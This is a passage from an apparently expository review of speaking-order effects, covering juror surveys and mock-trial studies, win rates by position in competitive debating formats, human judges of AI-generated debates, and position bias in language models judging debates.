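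The belief-adjustment model's contrast effect depends on jurors forming an intermediate opinion. The surveys suggest that most do so without being asked, but a fifth reported no leaning until they talked to other jurors.

### Leaning, deciding and remembering

The project's advisers recommended against asking jurors in the criminal survey when they had made up their minds, because lawyers could use the answers to challenge a verdict. The survey asked when they began leaning instead. A juror who has decided must already be leaning, so if only 9% had begun to lean during the opening statements, no more than 9% can have decided by then. This strengthens the case against the 80% claim. The civil survey did ask about deciding, and 46% of jurors said they had made up their minds during deliberation, far more than at any other stage.

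A more serious problem is that jurors described their past thoughts after they knew the verdict. In *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare*, a review of jury research, Diamond (2006) explains that people who know an outcome tend to see it as inevitable, which can change how they remember reaching it. Jurors from the same trial often disagree even about what happened in the jury room.

These errors could distort the results in either direction. A juror who voted to convict may remember having leaned that way all along, which would make opinions seem to form earlier and change less than they did. But judges tell jurors to keep an open mind, so some may not want to admit that an opening statement persuaded them. Others may not have noticed their views changing, just as Carbone's mock jurors did not.

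The wording of the question also seems to matter. Diamond describes interviews by Valerie Hans and Krista Sweigart with jurors from 14 civil trials, in which 63% said they were still neutral after the opening statements. Up to 37% may therefore have felt drawn to a side, compared with 9% in the criminal survey. The sample was small and the cases were different, but people may also find it easier to admit to a slight pull than to having "started leaning". Those who stayed neutral said they had followed the judge's instructions, had not yet heard any evidence, wanted to resist their emotions or simply had no view yet. Even if the true figure is close to 37%, it is less than half of 80%.

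### Following mock jurors through a trial

Researchers can avoid the problem of memory by asking mock jurors for their opinion several times during a trial. The result closest to the 80% claim comes from a simulated death penalty hearing that Diamond, Casper and colleagues described in 1996. Participants said whether they favoured a death sentence after each opening statement, each side's evidence, the closing speeches and the judge's instructions.

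About two-thirds of participants chose a verdict after the prosecutor's opening and never changed it. Another 4% changed after the defence's opening and kept that verdict. The remaining 30% changed later, but 12% of all participants returned to the verdict they had held after the openings. In total, about 82% ended with the verdict they had held before hearing any evidence.

The opening statements did not necessarily persuade all of that 82%. People often bring firm views about the death penalty to such a hearing, and someone who already supports it may favour a death sentence throughout. The prosecutor's opening also previewed the evidence accurately and almost completely, so a juror could weigh every witness carefully and still have no reason to change verdict. Participants also remained open, in that 94% changed either their verdict or their confidence in it during the hearing. The share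 favouring death was 39% after the openings, peaked at 54% after the prosecution expert's main testimony and ended at 48%.

Jurors changed their minds more often in other mock trials. Diamond reports that Hughes and Hsiao tracked opinions in four simulated cases in 1986, and that in three of them jurors were more likely to change the verdict they had favoured after the opening statements than to keep it.

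Opinions were even less stable in Polavin's own data. In 12 mock trials with 337 participants, only 26.7% kept the same leaning at every later point, and 57% finished with the leaning they had reported after opening statements. In another ten trials with 319 participants, 33.2% never changed their leaning. Opinions changed more when the sides disputed what had happened than when they disputed only how to interpret it.

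These figures are weaker evidence than the surveys of real jurors. The consultancy sells its expertise on jurors to lawyers, and Polavin uses the results to advise defence lawyers on whom to keep off a jury. Asking people for their opinion repeatedly may also make them change it more readily, as it did in some experiments on recency. However, participants in the second set of trials answered six to 17 times and were no less consistent than those in the first.

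About two-thirds of the people who never changed their minds sided with the plaintiff. Polavin suggests that confirmation bias favours the side people hear first, but also that an injured plaintiff may win lasting sympathy. The plaintiff presumably opened in every trial, so these data cannot separate the effect of going first from the effect of being the plaintiff.

An opening statement can influence people even when the evidence does not support it. Diamond describes an experiment by Pyszczynski and colleagues in which the defence lawyer promised an alibi witness who never appeared. Mock jurors who heard this promise were less inclined to convict than those who did not. The advantage disappeared when the prosecutor pointed out that the witness had not appeared. An early claim may therefore help a side most when its opponent cannot or does not answer it.

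### How a tentative leader changes the evidence

The best evidence for early influence comes from Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo, two psychologists at Cornell University. They tested whether people who tentatively favour one side read new evidence as more favourable to that side than it is. They call this "predecisional distortion" because it happens before the person decides.

The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes how they measured it. Participants read the background to a case and the opening arguments, followed by written statements from witnesses. As they went along, they recorded three things:

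1. which side each piece of evidence favoured;
2. which verdict they were currently leaning towards;
3. how confident they were that this verdict would win in the end.

At the end, the jurors gave a verdict without looking back. Distortion is how far someone's rating of a piece of evidence tilts towards the side they already favour. Suppose people with no leaning would rate a plumber's statement 5 on a nine-point scale, where higher numbers favour the tenant. If someone leaning towards the tenant rates it 5.4, the distortion is 0.4 points, and it is the same size if someone leaning towards the landlord rates it 4.6.

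In the first experiment, 126 students read a civil case and 122 read a criminal one. The second experiment used 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse. All the students had first watched a 20-minute video that the state shows to its jurors, telling jurors not to reach "hasty opinions or conclusions". Even so, 75% of the students showed some distortion. Among the prospective jurors, 85% did, and their distortion was about twice as large. In both groups, people distorted the evidence more when they were more confident in the leading verdict.

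The percentages probably overstate how many people are biased. If "some distortion" means any average tilt above zero, about half of unbiased people would show it by chance, because nobody rates evidence with perfect consistency. A result of 75% would then fit a group in which half the people were reliably biased, and 85% would fit one in which 70% were.

Because Carlson and Russo's participants formed their own leanings, existing beliefs could explain both those leanings and the later distortion. Someone who distrusts landlords, for example, may side with the tenant after the openings and also rate later evidence in the tenant's favour, without the first judgment having caused the second. The researchers thought the prospective jurors showed more distortion because they had brought stronger beliefs with them. But *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*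 cites several studies that found distortion even when experimenters created the initial preference. An early leaning can therefore cause the bias, even if existing beliefs account for some of it in Carlson and Russo's data.

The same paper reports that graduate students and university staff choosing between two wines distorted information by an average of 0.43 points on a nine-point scale. A distortion of this size is hard to notice in a single judgment, but it can add up over a trial. In the next table, a hypothetical judge in the flooded-kitchen dispute keeps a running score and has the tenant ahead by 1 point after the openings. Ten witnesses then testify, and the judge shifts the score for each one's testimony by 0.4 points towards whoever is leading.

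| True value of each witness | Final score without distortion | Final score with distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Tenant ahead by 1 | Tenant ahead by 5 |
| 0.3 points for the landlord | Landlord ahead by 2 | Tenant ahead by 2 |
| 1 point for the landlord | Landlord ahead by 9 | Landlord ahead by 11.4 |

Distortion reverses the result when the witnesses slightly favour the landlord. If they clearly favour the landlord, the tenant loses the lead after the second witness, and distortion then helps the landlord. An early lead therefore matters most when the evidence is close, and the side that the judge finds more convincing at first has that lead. The side that speaks first gains only if it takes the lead before its opponent's opening, which the judge may then interpret less favourably.

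This also explains how jurors can truthfully say that they waited to decide. Distortion requires only a tentative preference, which jurors can hold while still expecting to hear more, and they can still change sides if the evidence is strong enough. The 62% of criminal jurors who changed their minds may have interpreted the evidence to fit one leaning and then the opposite one. We cannot tell from the survey answers how many others would have changed their minds if they had interpreted each witness's testimony without any leaning.

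The experiments may exaggerate the effect because participants had to name a leading verdict repeatedly, which real jurors do not do, and stating a preference could strengthen it. The 20% of criminal jurors who reported no leaning before deliberation may have had little preference to bias their reading of the evidence.

Carlson and Russo recommend delaying any overall judgment as long as possible. They suggest telling jurors to avoid even a slight leaning until they have heard everything, which is stricter than telling them not to reach a conclusion. They also cite unpublished evidence that people can greatly reduce the bias once they know about it. But Carbone found that playing devil's advocate did not reduce coherence shifts.

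## Win rates by speaking position in competitive debating

Debating tournaments produce hundreds of verdicts in a few days. Judges hear each side answer the other live, an exchange that fixed-text experiments leave out, so tournament records could add a lot to the evidence on speaking order. However, most formats tie speaking order to side, so a difference in win rates could come from either.

### Speaking order in each format

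In British Parliamentary debating, two government teams support the motion (the statement under debate) and two opposition teams oppose it, with two speakers per team. The opening government and opening opposition teams alternate for the first four speeches, and the closing government and closing opposition teams alternate for the last four (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022, online appendix to *Self-Persuasion*). The government therefore always speaks first and the opposition always speaks last.

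Judges rank all four teams, so the two teams on the same side also compete with each other. Comparing them holds the side constant, but their tasks differ. The closing team must add a new argument consistent with what the opening team said. The last speaker on each side sums up the debate and may not add new arguments, which limits the advantage of making claims that nobody can answer.

In Lincoln-Douglas debates, which have one debater on each side, the affirmative speaks first and last, as Rostrum's *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)* (2012) explains. In return, the negative gets a longer rebuttal, six minutes against four. Some two-team parliamentary formats are similar. In the one that Andover's *Parliamentary Debate* describes, the government opens with a five-minute speech and closes with a three-minute summary, while both opposition speeches last eight minutes.

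In Public Forum, another two-team American format, opponents flip a coin before the debate. The winner chooses either a side or a speaking position, and the loser makes the other choice, so either side can speak first.

On debate.org, a website for written debates, the person who started a debate could argue for or against the proposition. Visitors voted on the winner.

| Format | Who opens | Who closes | Can results separate order from side? |
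|---|---|---|---|
| British Parliamentary | Government | Opposition | Only by comparing teams on the same side |
| Lincoln-Douglas | Affirmative | Affirmative | No |
| Two-team parliamentary (Andover's version) | Government | Government | No |
| Public Forum | Either side | The other side | Yes, but teams choose |
| debate.org | Either side | Usually the side against | Partly, but debaters choose |

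### Expert and lay judges of the same debates

Experienced judges might favour a position out of habit. In *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges*, Barnes tested this at a 2014 British Parliamentary tournament for 16 leading teams. Each of the 20 preliminary debates had its usual expert panel and at least one panel of three lay judges. The 40 lay volunteers were staff, faculty and students who had never taken part in competitive debating. They received about 30 minutes of instruction and deliberated separately from the experts.

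Both kinds of panel tended to rank the closing opposition higher and the opening government lower. The lay judges showed this tendency more strongly, especially in favouring the closing opposition. Barnes found much the same pattern in seven years of results from the same tournament and in the 2014 world championship. The lay judges could not have learned this tendency from debaters, so Barnes concluded that it comes from how the positions affect an audience.

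The two panels watched the same speeches, so they are not independent evidence. If the motions favoured the opposition, or the better teams happened to be in closing opposition, this would have affected both panels' rankings. A team scores three points for coming first and none for coming last, so the average is 1.5. Over 20 debates, chance alone can move a position's average by about half a point in either direction. The earlier tournaments make chance a less likely explanation for the pattern, but side and speaking order were linked in those tournaments too.

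The lay judges' instructions may also have affected the result. Barnes told them to accept or reject a claim as an ordinary educated person would, whether or not another debater had refuted it. This should have made replying less useful, but the last team still did well.

The three expert judges did not start deliberation with identical rankings in any of the 20 debates, and in about 30% of the debates their initial rankings differed greatly. When judges disagree this much, a small order effect only shows up over many debates.

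### Results from larger tournaments

The pattern Barnes found does not hold at every tournament. WUDC's *Motion Statistics* (2023), from the World Universities Debating Championship, gives results for nine preliminary rounds of 64 debates each. ABP's *Motion Statistics* (2020), from an Asian championship, covers six rounds of 40 debates each. The table shows each position's average points across the rounds.

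| Position | WUDC 2023 | ABP 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening government | 1.48 | 1.56 |
| Opening opposition | 1.75 | 1.51 |
| Closing government | 1.32 | 1.54 |
| Closing opposition | 1.45 | 1.40 |

The closing opposition, which speaks last, came third of the four positions at WUDC and last at ABP. At WUDC the opening opposition did best, outscoring the closing opposition in eight of the nine rounds. Both teams argue the same side, so a general advantage for the opposition can't explain the difference. It could be a primacy effect, or the opening team may use the best arguments before the closing team speaks.

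A team's points equal the number of teams it beats, so the same figures show how often opposition teams ranked above government teams: 55% of the time at WUDC and 48% at ABP. Motions vary so much that nine give only a rough estimate. If these nine are a fair sample of possible motions, the 95% interval for the WUDC figure is about 48% to 62%.

Individual motions had much larger effects. Government teams ranked above opposition teams in only 29% of comparisons when WUDC teams debated whether friendlier ties with China were in Taiwan's interest. They did so in 71% when ABP teams debated a proposal to legalise and promote university bonds, although the speaking order was the same. At a smaller tournament, IIT Bombay's *Motion Statistics* show the closing opposition averaging 1.20 points on the first motion and 1.87 on the second, with 30 debates on each. Results from one motion are therefore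 weak evidence about the effect of a speaking position.

At the Australasian and World Schools championships, two teams debate and each finishes with a short reply speech. The affirmative, the side in favour of the motion, gives the last reply, so it speaks both first and last. Even so, the negative won 172 of the 312 preliminary debates (55%) in Australs' *Motion Statistics* (2015). The 95% interval is about 50% to 61%, so this is only weak evidence of a negative advantage, but speaking first and last didn't give the affirmative a large lead. At the World Schools championship, the affirmative won 61 of the 114 debates (54%) in the first four rounds, according to WSDC's *Motion Statistics* (2025).

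A Canadian tournament at McGill University in 2006 also used a format where the government spoke first and last. Government teams won 43.6% of 188 debates, but the difference between the sides was no longer significant after adjusting for team strength and other factors. Government teams could move one minute from their opening speech to their closing speech. Those that did were about 21 percentage points less likely to win, after the same adjustment. Teams with weak cases may have preferred a shorter opening, so the extra minute at the end did not necessarily harm them. Still, the result does not support the common belief among debaters that more time at the end helps.

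### The votes on debate.org

The largest apparent advantage for the last speaker comes from written debates. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, used debate.org records to test language models as judges, and reported how people had voted. They included only debates of three to five rounds that neither side forfeited and that one side won by more than two votes.

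| Length of debate | Side in favour won | Side against won |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Four rounds | 44.9% | 55.1% |
| Five rounds | 37.9% | 62.1% |

The side against often spoke last, which the researchers think probably explains its lead. The lead did not grow with each extra round, as in the belief-adjustment calculation, or fade steadily, as feature debate would suggest. However, people who choose longer debates may differ from those who choose shorter ones.

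Liu, Liu and He also tested a rule that always names the last speaker as the winner. It was right in 67.5% of 6,058 debates. Always naming the side against would have been right at most 63.1% of the time, if the two sets of figures describe the same debates. The two rules give different answers only when the side in favour spoke last, so that side must have won more than half of the debates it closed, even though it lost most debates overall. Each side therefore won more often when it spoke last, which an advantage for the side against can't explain.

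The 67.5% figure probably overstates how far individual voters leaned towards the last speaker, because it counts only clear wins. If five people vote independently on each debate, and each has a 55% chance of choosing the last speaker, the last speaker wins 66% of the debates that end 4–1 or 5–0.

Self-selection is a more serious problem. The person who opened a debate on the site had usually proposed it, and the opponent decided whether to accept. A skilled debater could accept only debates that seemed easy to win, because the proposition was badly worded or the other debater was weak. Those who accepted, and so spoke last, would then win more often even if speaking order had no influence on voters. To separate the effects of selection and order, a researcher could compare debates between the same two people, or adjust for each debater's record in other debates.

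### Lincoln-Douglas and Public Forum records

Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer assembled a large open dataset of American college Lincoln-Douglas debates. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, where both work, they tested for side bias over twelve years, both overall and on particular topics. An overall bias would be harder to blame on one badly chosen motion than a bias at one tournament. But college Lincoln-Douglas uses one topic for a whole season, so even thousands of debates would cover only about twelve topics.

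Even a precise estimate from these data would combine the effect of speaking last with the effects of the burden of proof and the negative's longer rebuttal. Speaking last could therefore be a large advantage even if both sides won equally often.

Public Forum could provide better evidence because each side sometimes speaks first and sometimes second. In Rostrum, the debate coach Aarron Schurevich writes that teams often compete to speak second because they believe the last speech leaves a lasting impression and lets them choose their final points with hindsight. He thinks this is only half right. Each team has a four-minute rebuttal. The first team has to answer only a four-minute case, but the second should answer both the opposing case and the opposing rebuttal, which total eight minutes. If judges don't insist on this, the second team speaks last without having to do the extra work.

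This argument comes from a coach, and no published study appears to report Public Forum win rates by speaking position with side held constant. A simple count of wins by second speakers would be misleading because it could confuse the effect of side with the effect of order. Suppose Con wins 55% of debates on a topic and order has no effect. If every team that won the coin flip chose to speak second, and every team that lost it chose Con, the second speakers would all be Pro and would win only 45% of their debates.

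Researchers could correct for this by comparing teams that spoke first with teams that spoke second while arguing the same side. They would need debates in both orders, which would not exist if all teams followed the strategy in the example. They would also need to adjust for skill, because experienced teams may choose differently after the flip. The flip is random, but it only decides which team chooses, so comparing its winners and losers would measure the value of having a choice.

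### Explanations for the opposition's advantage

The burden of proof is a plausible reason for the opposition doing better at some tournaments. The government usually has to show that a change would be worthwhile, while the opposition only needs to raise enough doubt. This could explain why the negative did slightly better at the Australasian championship despite speaking neither first nor last. It would also lower the results of both government teams in British Parliamentary debates, as happened at WUDC. But the government side did slightly better at ABP, so either the burden has little effect or the choice of motions can outweigh it.

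The choice of motion also affects results in Australasian debates. Teams get three motions and can veto one. Affirmative teams vetoed a motion about selectively erasing other people's memories 34 times, and negative teams only three times. Vetoes should remove many of the motions that look unfair, but teams do not always recognise an unfair motion. Only nine affirmative teams vetoed a motion to make university trustees personally liable for sexual crimes between students, and the affirmative lost 18 of the 26 debates on it.

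Preparation time may matter more in British Parliamentary debates, where teams learn the motion only 15 minutes beforehand (Leiden University, *Louis Honée winner at European Universities Debating Championship*, 2020). The opening government must speak as soon as that time ends. With seven-minute speeches, the opening opposition has another seven minutes to think, the closing government has 28 and the closing opposition has 35. This fits the opening government's weak results in Barnes's data. At WUDC in 2023, however, the closing teams did worse than the opening teams on their own side, so having to find new arguments hurt them more than any extra time helped. In Lincoln-Douglas and Public Forum, debaters know the topic well in advance, so the first speaker doesn't have this disadvantage.

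The chance to reply gives a different prediction. After the opening government's second speech, the opposition side speaks three more times. Two government speeches follow the opening opposition's last speech, one opposition speech follows the closing government's, and none follows the closing opposition's. A team can interrupt these later speeches with short questions, but it can't give another speech. If unanswered attacks were the main influence, the closing opposition would do best, followed by the closing government, the opening opposition and the opening government. Barnes's results match this prediction for first and last place. The WUDC results do not, since the closing government came last, and neither do the ABP results, where the closing opposition came last.

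### What random assignment can separate

One clear advantage of tournaments over debate.org is that debaters do not choose their side. Schwardmann and colleagues used this to study whether arguing for a position makes people believe it. At two in-person and two online tournaments, the organisers randomly assigned debaters to the government or opposition side in each round. The two groups were similar in age, experience, past success and prior beliefs. Any systematic difference that appeared afterwards could therefore come from the assignment rather than from people choosing positions they already held.

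Being assigned a side changed what debaters believed. Before the debate started, those who had to support the motion held factual beliefs that were about 7 points more favourable to it, on a 100-point scale, than those who had to oppose it. Their confidence in the case for the motion was about 6 points higher. Part of the difference in confidence seems to come from preparation, when debaters think mostly of arguments for their own side.

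Randomly assigning teams to sides can remove self-selection from win rates. If stronger teams are equally likely to argue either side, skill cannot explain a lasting gap between government and opposition. But if the government always speaks first, random assignment can't separate the effect of side from the effect of speaking order. An organiser would have to assign side and speaking order independently to do that.

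In a two-team format, a clean estimate would need the following:

1. A random draw decides which team supports the motion, and a second draw decides which team speaks first.
2. Both sides have the same speaking time and the same number of speeches, whichever order they speak in.
3. Teams debate many motions, each of them in both orders.
4. Judges record a verdict for every debate, including close ones.

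Even averaged over the motions, the difference in win rates between speaking orders would reflect both how debaters use the last word and how judges respond to order.

Such a study would need about 780 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point order difference, where the last speaker wins 55% of the time, and about 3,100 to detect a five-point difference. WUDC had 576 preliminary debates in 2023, so a few large tournaments could supply the 780. Public Forum would need only a small rule change, with one coin flip for sides and another for order.

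More data from existing formats would not separate the effect of speaking last from the effect of side. *Summary for Debaters* describes an analysis that compared ways of ranking teams, using 337 British Parliamentary tournaments from 2020 to 2024. Records on that scale could give a very precise average result for each position, but the opposition would still have spoken last in every debate. No published study appears to have assigned side and order independently in competitive debating, so there is still no clean estimate of how speaking last affects results.

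## Human judges of AI debates

AI debates avoid some of the problems with tournament records. A researcher can assign the sides, fix the speeches and show the same exchange in one order to some people and in the reverse order to others. The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues at Brown University provides the most detailed figures by speaking position. These figures suggest a large primacy effect, but the researchers never showed any story in both orders.

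### The Brown University experiment

The study used four short mysteries with known culprits. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. One debater correctly accuses Fiona, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet, and the other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose coat has large pockets.

Language models wrote each debate as six alternating speeches, in three stages:

1. Each side retells the story, choosing facts that help its case but accusing nobody.
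2. Each side accuses its suspect and explains the evidence.
3. Each side answers the other's accusation without adding new evidence.

The same side went first at every stage, so its opponent always spoke last. Each participant read one debate and never saw the original mystery. They opened the speeches in sequence, could look back at earlier ones, and gave one verdict at the end. A correct verdict earned a 50-cent bonus. Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded 31 who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast.

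The study's main aim was to test four rhetorical manipulations: anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon and extra length. So most participants read a debate in which one side used one of these, while 72 read an unmanipulated debate. The table shows how often participants identified the side that used the manipulation. The figures for manipulated debates are calculated from the other two rows.

| Debates | Readers | Correct when the culprit's accuser opened | Correct when it closed | Order difference |
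|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 369 | 63% | 41% | −21.5 points |
| Unmanipulated | 72 | 75% | 32% | −42.5 points |
| Manipulated | 297 | 60% | 43% | −16.5 points |

If the stories were equally difficult, going first raised a side's share of verdicts to about 11 percentage points above an even split. On the same scale, the rhetorical manipulations added 8.6 points. The unmanipulated debates gave the most striking but least precise figures, with a 95% interval for the order difference of −63 to −22 points.

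Liu and colleagues also report that readers chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. Each side received the manipulations equally often, so this gap is not evidence of primacy independent of the gap in accuracy. Both gaps reflect that about 58% of readers of manipulated debates chose the first speaker.

The closing side lost ground even though it went last, but going last gave it less of an advantage than in most debates. The models wrote their rebuttals to answer a fixed summary of the opponent's accusation, not the opponent's latest speech. The final speech therefore did not reply to the one before it, and each accusation received one answer, so the closing side had no extra reply.

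### Four stories in one order each

The culprit's accuser spoke first in *Our Quarterback Is Missing* and *The Diamond Necklace*, and last in *The Missing Briefcase* and *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy*. Liu and colleagues write that this balance let them estimate the effect of speaking order without confounding. It separates order from the manipulations but not from the stories, because each story used only one order.

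The order result is also exploratory, because the preregistered hypotheses concerned the manipulations and a comparison of human and model judges, not order. Its p-value is below 0.001, so chance differences between readers are unlikely to explain it, but the p-value does not account for differences between stories.

The paper breaks accuracy down by story only for the 242 readers whose written reasons the researchers analysed. The next table compares their accuracy on each story with votes on 5-Minute Mystery, a website where people read the full stories and judge whether each suspect is guilty.

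| Story | Culprit's accuser | Debate readers who were correct | Website votes of "guilty" for the culprit | Website votes of "guilty" for the innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | Opened | 72% | 82% | 34% |
| Necklace | Opened | 66% | 58% | 55% |
| Leprechaun | Closed | 51% | 88% | 25% |
| Briefcase | Closed | 29% | 66% | 48% |

Accuracy differed by 22 points between the Leprechaun and Briefcase debates, which had the same speaking order. That difference is as large as the overall gap between the two orders. If order had no effect and stories had been assigned to orders at random, there would be a one-in-six chance that the culprit's accuser spoke first in both of the two stories with the highest accuracy.

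Judging by the website votes, each order had one easy story and one hard one, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Website readers could barely choose between the suspects in the necklace story, yet two-thirds of the debate readers got it right, while only half the debate readers chose the culprit in the Leprechaun story, even though nearly all the website votes on him were "guilty". Six language models that judged the unmanipulated debates also did no better when the culprit's accuser opened (5 of 12 verdicts correct) than when it closed (8 of 12), but the models may have had position biases of their own.

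Readers chose between two suspects, so difficulty alone would also tend to push their accuracy towards 50%. Their accuracy was 41%, which is worse than guessing. If order had no effect, the Leprechaun and Briefcase debates, taken together, must have made the innocent suspects look guiltier than the culprits.

That is possible, because a debate can be harder or easier than the story behind it. In the necklace debates, 29 of the 34 readers who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. The speeches had pointed out the dents in the carpet, which website readers had to notice for themselves. Readers of the Leprechaun and Briefcase debates cited physical evidence only three times in total. The debates in which the culprit's accuser opened may simply have contained better evidence.

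The results cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because the values in every row of the next table produce the observed 63% and 41%. The first two columns give the accuracy readers would have reached if order had no influence.

| Quarterback and Necklace | Leprechaun and Briefcase | Effect of opening on a side's share | Order difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | +11 points | −22 points |
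| 57% | 47% | +6 points | −12 points |
| 63% | 41% | 0 | 0 |
| 68% | 36% | −5 points | +10 points |

In the last row, speaking last helps, but the difference between the stories hides the effect. The website votes make the upper rows more plausible than the lower ones, so some primacy effect seems likely, but its size is unknown.

The side that spoke first was also always called "Side A", so a preference for that label would look like primacy.

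Liu and colleagues have released the participants' responses, which would allow a full breakdown by story. But no reanalysis can separate the effect of story from the effect of order. A new experiment using the same speeches would be a better test. Because the speeches don't depend on the opponent's exact wording, a researcher could swap the two speeches in each stage, switch the labels for half the readers, and show the debates to new people. With about 170 readers, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 21.5 points.

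### How other studies handled order

Other researchers have mostly tried to reduce order effects instead of measuring them in people. Khan and colleagues had two models argue simultaneously over questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The 21 human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the answer choices. Model judges assessed every transcript in both orders, but testing people this way requires a separate group for each order.

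High accuracy limits how large an order effect can be. If the correct side came first in half the debates, an average of 88% means that accuracy in the worse order was at least 76%, so the two orders could differ by at most 24 points. This limit does not apply if the correct side usually came first. Kenton and colleagues report that an earlier 2024 study always put the correct answer first when it ran debates in a single order. If judges favour whatever comes first, that arrangement inflates their accuracy.

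In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. In each of three rounds, debater A spoke, then debater B, then the judge, who could question either of them. Across 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% afterwards. The researchers break this result down by the judges' prior beliefs and confidence, so it is unclear how much accuracy depended on speaking order. If the correct side spoke first in half the debates, accuracy could have differed by up to 60 points between the two orders (100% and 40%) and still averaged 70%.

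The judges' questions may have reduced the advantage of speaking last. A judge who heard a surprising claim from debater B could ask debater A about it in the next round, unless B made the claim in the final speech.

The newest of these experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, comes closest to a usable design. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, such as whether the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers then swapped the order of the arguments within each round, which gave 200 debates. The paper cites Khan and colleagues for this approach, as well as a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which the debaters also had a text that the judge could not see.

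They avoided sequential turns because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* had found that these could bias a judge towards the second speaker. The Brown experiment appeared to show the opposite effect. The earlier study used subjective questions and let the second speaker answer the first speaker's latest argument, which the Brown design did not allow.

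Each participant judged one debate. Among the 92 people who judged alone and answered about the same statements before and after the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The published tables divide the human results by procedure and prior belief, but not by which side came first. Swapping the order of the arguments prevents a general preference for the first or second argument from systematically favouring the truth, but the average accuracy does not show whether people had one.

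The researchers have made their data public, so others could look for an order effect. Another 232 people judged a debate individually before discussing it with a group. If the 324 verdicts were split about evenly between the two orders, comparing them would estimate the order difference to within about 11 percentage points. Unlike the debates in the Brown data, these ran in both orders, so the result would not depend on which topics had the true side first.

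### Comparing the results with the theories

For a short series of arguments with one verdict at the end, the belief-adjustment model predicts primacy only if the material is simple. The Brown debates could count as either simple or complex. They were about 600 to 800 words long and concerned small mysteries such as a stolen trophy, but readers had to compare two interpretations of the same evidence.

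More specifically, readers may have formed an opinion from the opening speech and then adjusted it too little. They had no earlier view of the suspects, and the opening speech gave them their first account of what had happened. A judge who reasons this way shows primacy in the calculation for a two-round debate. Participants in Engel and colleagues' theft case showed recency, but they read separate items of evidence instead of two competing accounts. The COVID-19 and science debates may produce less primacy because the judges recorded an answer before the first speech.

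Haugtvedt and Wegener's theory predicts more primacy among people who think hard. The counts in the Brown paper allow a rough check. Among the 242 readers whose reasons the researchers analysed, accuracy was 69% when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 40% when it spoke last. Among the other 127, most of whom gave no reason, it was 52% and 43%. The gap was 29 points in the first group and 9 in the second, which fits the theory if people who explained themselves had thought harder. But careful readers would also benefit more from clearer evidence, so a difference between the stories could produce the same pattern. The difference between the two gaps is also small enough to be due to chance.

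In feature debate, the last-mover advantage comes from revealing a fact that the opponent has no turn left to answer. The experiment does not test this advantage because the Brown debaters could not introduce new evidence in their rebuttals. If the last speaker could reveal new facts, recency might outweigh the apparent primacy.

### Questions with no known answer

Liu and colleagues could compare 63% with 41% because they knew who was guilty. In a debate over whether a city should ban cars from its centre, there is no answer key to check the verdicts against. If the side in favour speaks first and wins 61% of the votes, its case may be stronger, or the audience may prefer whichever side it hears first.

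Showing the reversed debate to a second group separates these explanations, as in the flooded-kitchen example. If the side in favour wins 61% when it opens and 51% when it closes, the order difference is −10 points, but that side averages 56% over the two orders. Researchers should assign people to the two groups at random, because otherwise the groups' opinions about cars may differ by more than the effect of order.

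Having audiences vote before and after the debate does not replace this comparison. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) used such votes to measure how far AI debaters moved human audiences. The change between votes accounts for people's initial beliefs, but it still combines the effect of the arguments with the effect of their order. The researchers also found that when both sides argued reasonably well, audiences relied more on their personal beliefs about the motion than on the debaters' strategies. Order may therefore affect undecided people most, and the first vote would identify them.

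Average accuracy can hide an order effect even when the answer is known. Across both orders, 190 of the 369 Brown readers (51%) identified the culprit, close to the rate expected from guessing, but 61% chose the side that spoke first.

If the verdict on a factual question changes with the order of the arguments, as when readers accuse Fiona in one order and Colonel Barrow in the other, at least one verdict is wrong. If the verdict on a question of values changes, such as whether to support the car ban, neither verdict has to be mistaken, but the audience's view is not settled enough for either one to represent it.

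## Language models as judges of debates

Researchers often use language models to judge debates because a model can assess thousands of them cheaply. The model receives the whole exchange as text, followed by a question about who won. Its verdict may depend on who spoke last (an order effect) or on which debater the question names first (prompt position bias).

### Separating speaking order from prompt position

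Suppose a model judges the flooded-kitchen dispute and the two cases are equally strong. Speaking last raises a side's win rate by 10 points and speaking first lowers it by 10. Coming second in the question raises it by 5 and coming first lowers it by 5. The tenant would then win this often:

| | Question names tenant first | Question names tenant second |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant speaks first | 35% | 45% |
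| Tenant speaks last | 55% | 65% |

The order difference is +20 points in either column. But if the question always named the debaters in the order they spoke, the experimenter would compare 35% with 65% and report +30 points. If it always named the last speaker first, the result would be +10 points. To separate the effect of speaking order from that of naming order, the experimenter has to keep the question the same while reversing the speeches, or test all four combinations. The same applies to labels, because a model may prefer "B" to "A" whichever side it stands for.

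When two debaters write simultaneously, or when a model compares two unrelated answers, there is no speaking order, only the order in which the two texts appear in the prompt.

### GPT-3.5 and the closing side

Liu, Liu and He tested GPT-3.5 on 1,300 written debates from debate.org. They chose the debates so that each side spoke last in half of them. They also balanced the outcomes, so that each side won half of the debates in which it spoke first and half of those in which it spoke last, according to visitors' votes. When testing the effect of speaking order, they always named the side in favour first in the question, which kept prompt position constant.

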